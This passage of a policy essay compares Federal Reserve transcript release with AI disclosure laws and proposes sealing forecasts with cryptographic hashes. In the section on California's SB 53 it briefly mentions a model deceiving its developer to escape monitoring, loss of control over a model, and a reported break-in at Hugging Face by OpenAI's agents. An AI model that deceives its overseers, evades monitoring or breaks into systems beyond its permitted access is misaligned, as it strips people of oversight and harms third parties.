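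The delay is meant to protect a "candid and free exchange of views," according to the Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* (2017). It was then shorter than the delays planned by the Bank of England (eight years), the Bank of Japan (ten) and the European Central Bank (20). Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed in 1993, had opposed publication even with a delay because he feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements."

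Researchers could test his prediction because they had transcripts from before 1993, when members thought they were speaking in private, and from afterwards, when they knew the transcripts would eventually be published. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared how often members openly disagreed with Greenspan's interest rate proposals between 1989 and 1997. Members challenged him less after the change, even when the researchers allowed for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, Meade and Stasavage also looked at official votes, which the Fed had published both before and after 1993, and found that the new rule had not affected voting, as expected.

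The transcripts also showed more disagreement than an evaluator could have seen from the votes alone. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, counted disagreements over the same period. Voting members spoke against Greenspan's rate proposal 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. (These are corrected figures. The original article gave 28% and 34% for spoken disagreement.)

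Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the same eight years of transcripts, following the 19 people who were members when the rule changed. They measured the average change in how each member spoke during the debate on interest rates. They also compared newcomers with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience at the Fed, expecting newcomers to react more strongly because they still had reputations to build.

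| Measure, per member and meeting | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +30% | No clear difference |
| Times the member spoke | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |

(The extra changes are percentages of the average level before 1993.)

Members made fewer, longer and more technical speeches and asked one another fewer questions. The averages alone don't prove that publication caused this, because the economy was changing and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed some short interruptions. The comparison with newcomers is more convincing because the economy and the editing affected everyone.

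Newcomers also became more reluctant than experienced members to disagree with Greenspan. But Hansen and colleagues found no clear change in dissent for the committee as a whole, whereas Meade and Stasavage found a decline. This may be because the two teams measured dissent differently. Meade and Stasavage used a record of what each member said about the proposal, while Hansen's team estimated the chance of dissent from the topics a member talked about.

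The rule also had a benefit that Greenspan hadn't predicted. In the earlier part of each meeting, when members describe the state of the economy, newcomers cited more data and raised a wider range of topics than before, which suggests they were preparing more thoroughly. Their choice of topics also had more influence on what their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, went on to discuss. Hansen and colleagues conclude that this gain in preparation was at least as important as the loss of frankness. Neither study shows whether the rule led the committee to set interest rates better or worse.

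An AI company's board might respond similarly. Directors who expected outsiders to read their minutes in five years might check an accusation before acting on it, but a new director might hesitate to contradict the chief executive. The size of the effect could be quite different, because Fed officials are prominent public figures and many AI safety staff are not.

### The incentive to leave things unwritten

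The frankest transcripts exist only because members didn't know anyone was keeping them. No organisation can rely on their not knowing twice, because people who know about a release rule can move the real discussion somewhere without a record.

This may have happened to some extent at the Fed. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Chairman Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such conversations explain their results, because the effects were stronger among the presidents of the regional banks, who worked outside Washington and had fewer chances to talk to Greenspan privately.

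The Fed had also once stopped keeping a record that it was due to publish. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, the Fed kept detailed accounts of its discussions from 1936 and began releasing them in 1964, with a delay of about five years after each meeting. It stopped keeping them in 1976, when it expanded its shorter published summaries. The Fed doesn't say that it stopped for fear of exposure, but a lawsuit was then seeking faster access to its policy records.

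AI companies can avoid writing things down more easily than public bodies can. OpenAI's former board used disappearing email, and WilmerHale delivered its findings on Sam Altman's dismissal orally. A rule that only requires companies to publish their records after five years would encourage them to keep fewer records. A better rule would let directors talk privately but require the organisation to write a short record of each major decision, covering the options, the evidence, the reasons and any dissent.

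Publishing opinions first and names later could also protect frankness. Fed officials submit individual economic forecasts, which the Fed releases after five years with each official's name replaced by a number. For forecasts made before 2016, it waits ten years to release the key that matches numbers to names. An AI developer could do the same with its staff's estimates of how dangerous a new model was. On a small team, though, colleagues might recognise one another's views without the key.

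### What the law requires for AI

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to give regulators fuller records than the public gets. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also creates a series of dated documents. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The public can't request these summaries.

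The Fed publishes its transcripts after about five years, but California's act never requires developers to publish the passages they redact. Developers must keep the full text for five years and may then delete those passages, so an investigator who wants them has to get them before then.

From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. The report could provide a useful total, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would count, and readers of an anonymised report may not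 be able to tell whether it was included.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described an earlier form of the act, which required a yearly independent audit and gave state officials access to unredacted safety protocols. The current act appears to omit the audit requirement. Instead, large developers must describe the role of third parties in their risk assessments.

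According to Davis Polk, another law firm, the amended redaction rules are close to California's and likewise require developers to explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also send the state's Department of Financial Services summaries of internal risk assessments every three months, unless the department agrees to another schedule.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, their full safety frameworks and a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public gets only summaries, and only when publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale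 risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta declined in 2025. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

Outsiders know far less about the US federal government's voluntary arrangement for testing the most advanced models. In August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would not release its updated framework. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the public wouldn't learn which companies were covered, what criteria the testers used, who the government's "trusted partners" were or how they reached their conclusions. Cato accepted that some details could help attackers, but saw no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model. Without a list of tests, an evaluator can't even calculate bounds on how often models pass. And because the framework is secret, outsiders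 can't check whether it provides for later release.

| Arrangement | Who gets the fuller record | What the public gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer keeps redacted text; the state receives incident reports and risk summaries | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions explained | In force |
| RAISE Act | The developer keeps redacted text; the state receives risk summaries | Much the same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
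| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | Summaries, where necessary | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties |
| US federal testing | The government and its chosen partners | Neither the criteria nor the results | Voluntary |

The two state laws and the EU code set no date for making the fuller record public. They may help officials prevent harm, but someone evaluating a company in 2036 could still have only the reduced version. Lawmakers could change this by requiring developers to publish redacted passages after a set period unless a regulator agreed that the original reason for secrecy still applied.

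### How to seal a document

Even with a release date, readers may suspect that someone rewrote the document in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment guards against this. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. A funder could use one as follows:

1. The funder finishes the document and adds a long string of random characters.
2. It runs the file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a code of 64 letters and digits.
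3. It publishes the code somewhere it can't backdate, such as a newspaper, and keeps the file secret.
4. When the release date comes, it publishes the file, including the random characters.
5. Anyone can run the file through the same function and check that the result matches the published code.

Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code. Finding two files with the same SHA-256 code would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best known general method, far more than any computer could make. The random characters stop outsiders from guessing the contents. Without them, if the file contained only "yes" or "no," anyone could calculate the code for each word and see which one matched.

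Hash functions can weaken with age. In 2017, researchers made two different files with the same code under SHA-1, a standard from the 1990s. For a record that will stay sealed for decades, an organisation could publish codes from two unrelated functions, so that a forger would have to defeat both.

A match proves that the file existed by the time the code appeared and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that anything in the file is true. A company could seal a false account of a safety test, and the file would still match.

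A match doesn't prove that the record is complete either. A funder could seal one forecast that a project will succeed and another that it will fail, then open whichever turned out to be right. An independent register could prevent this by listing one code for each grant and requiring the funder to open them all. Evaluators could also count the codes to get the total they need to calculate bounds.

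The funder could still refuse to open a file or claim to have lost it. Leaving a copy with a library or another outside body would help. Even without an outside copy, a refusal would be more informative than ordinary silence, because an organisation that has published a code for a document can't easily claim that it never had the document.

Commitments also allow partial redaction. The funder calculates a separate code for each section, using different random characters each time, and publishes all the codes. On the release date, it can open the forecast and the reasons but keep a paragraph about the lead researcher's health sealed. Readers can check the open sections and see how many are still sealed, but they have to trust the funder's explanation for sealing them.

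### A sealed grant

In a hypothetical case, a foundation gives a university group $300,000 in January 2027 to develop a test that detects when language models deceive their users. The program officer writes two pages, and the foundation publishes the pages' code on an independent register. The foundation opens the file in January 2030.

| What the officer wrote in 2027 | What an evaluator finds in 2030 |
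|---|---|
| 70% chance that the group releases a working test by the end of 2029 | The group released one in 2028 |
| 30% chance that at least two AI developers adopt it | One developer has adopted it, and another says it "drew on" the group's ideas |
| Adoption means that a developer names the test in a published safety report | Only the first developer has done so |
| Main reason for the grant: no other funder is interested | A second foundation had offered to pay for the project |

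The sealed file lets the evaluator see that the group achieved the first aim and missed the second. Without it, the foundation could count the second developer and announce that the grant had met its goal. Missing the second aim doesn't make the grant a mistake, because the officer had put the chance of that at 70%. The discovery about the other foundation is more damaging, because it suggests that the test might have existed anyway and that the officer didn't check carefully enough. The seal proves what reason the officer gave, but the evaluator needed outside evidence to learn that the reason was wrong.

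A large set of forecasts can reveal much more about an officer's judgement than a single one. Suppose the foundation opens 40 files, and in each an officer had given a project a 30% chance of success. If the forecasts were sound, about 12 of the projects should have succeeded. If only four did, the officers were probably too optimistic. Assuming the projects' chances were independent, sound forecasts would lead to four or fewer successes only about once in 400 times.

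The file would take less time than the public write-ups that Open Philanthropy abandoned, because the same two pages could serve as the internal record. But officers who know that outsiders will read their forecasts may write more cautiously, as Fed members spoke more cautiously after 1993. They might also define success so that it is easy to achieve. A reader would notice this in 2030, but by then the foundation might have renewed the grant.

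### Does the evidence arrive too late?

Even the Fed faces complaints that it waits too long to release its records. In October 2026, a former Richmond Fed official called for it to publish transcripts and staff forecasts sooner to increase accountability (Koroes, 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*). The delay can exceed the nominal five years because the Fed releases a whole calendar year of transcripts at a time, so many stay closed for six years, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*.

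On that schedule, the newest AI records open to the public in December 2026 would date from 2020, about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Records of Altman's dismissal in November 2023 would probably open in early 2029, but Elon Musk's lawsuit had made much of the evidence public by early 2026. A five-year delay is too long for anyone deciding whether a company's next model is safe to release. Delayed release can't replace regulators and auditors who see the evidence now, particularly where a mistake could be irreversible.

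Old records are still useful for judging organisations and people, who usually outlast AI models. A donor choosing between two funders in 2032 would benefit from knowing how accurate each one's 2027 forecasts were. A release rule can also affect behaviour immediately. Under the Fed's new rule, members began to prepare more and argue less, years before anyone outside could read what they had said.

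The speed of AI development is also a reason for shorter delays. If a technique is obsolete after 18 months, a developer has little commercial reason to keep an old test of it secret for five years. Google DeepMind's reported embargo on strategic papers lasted only six months. A developer could publish the list of safety tests when it releases a model, the main results within a few months, and the full reports when a newer model replaces it or after two years, whichever comes first. The Fed already staggers its releases this way, publishing a statement after each meeting, minutes three weeks later and transcripts after about five years.
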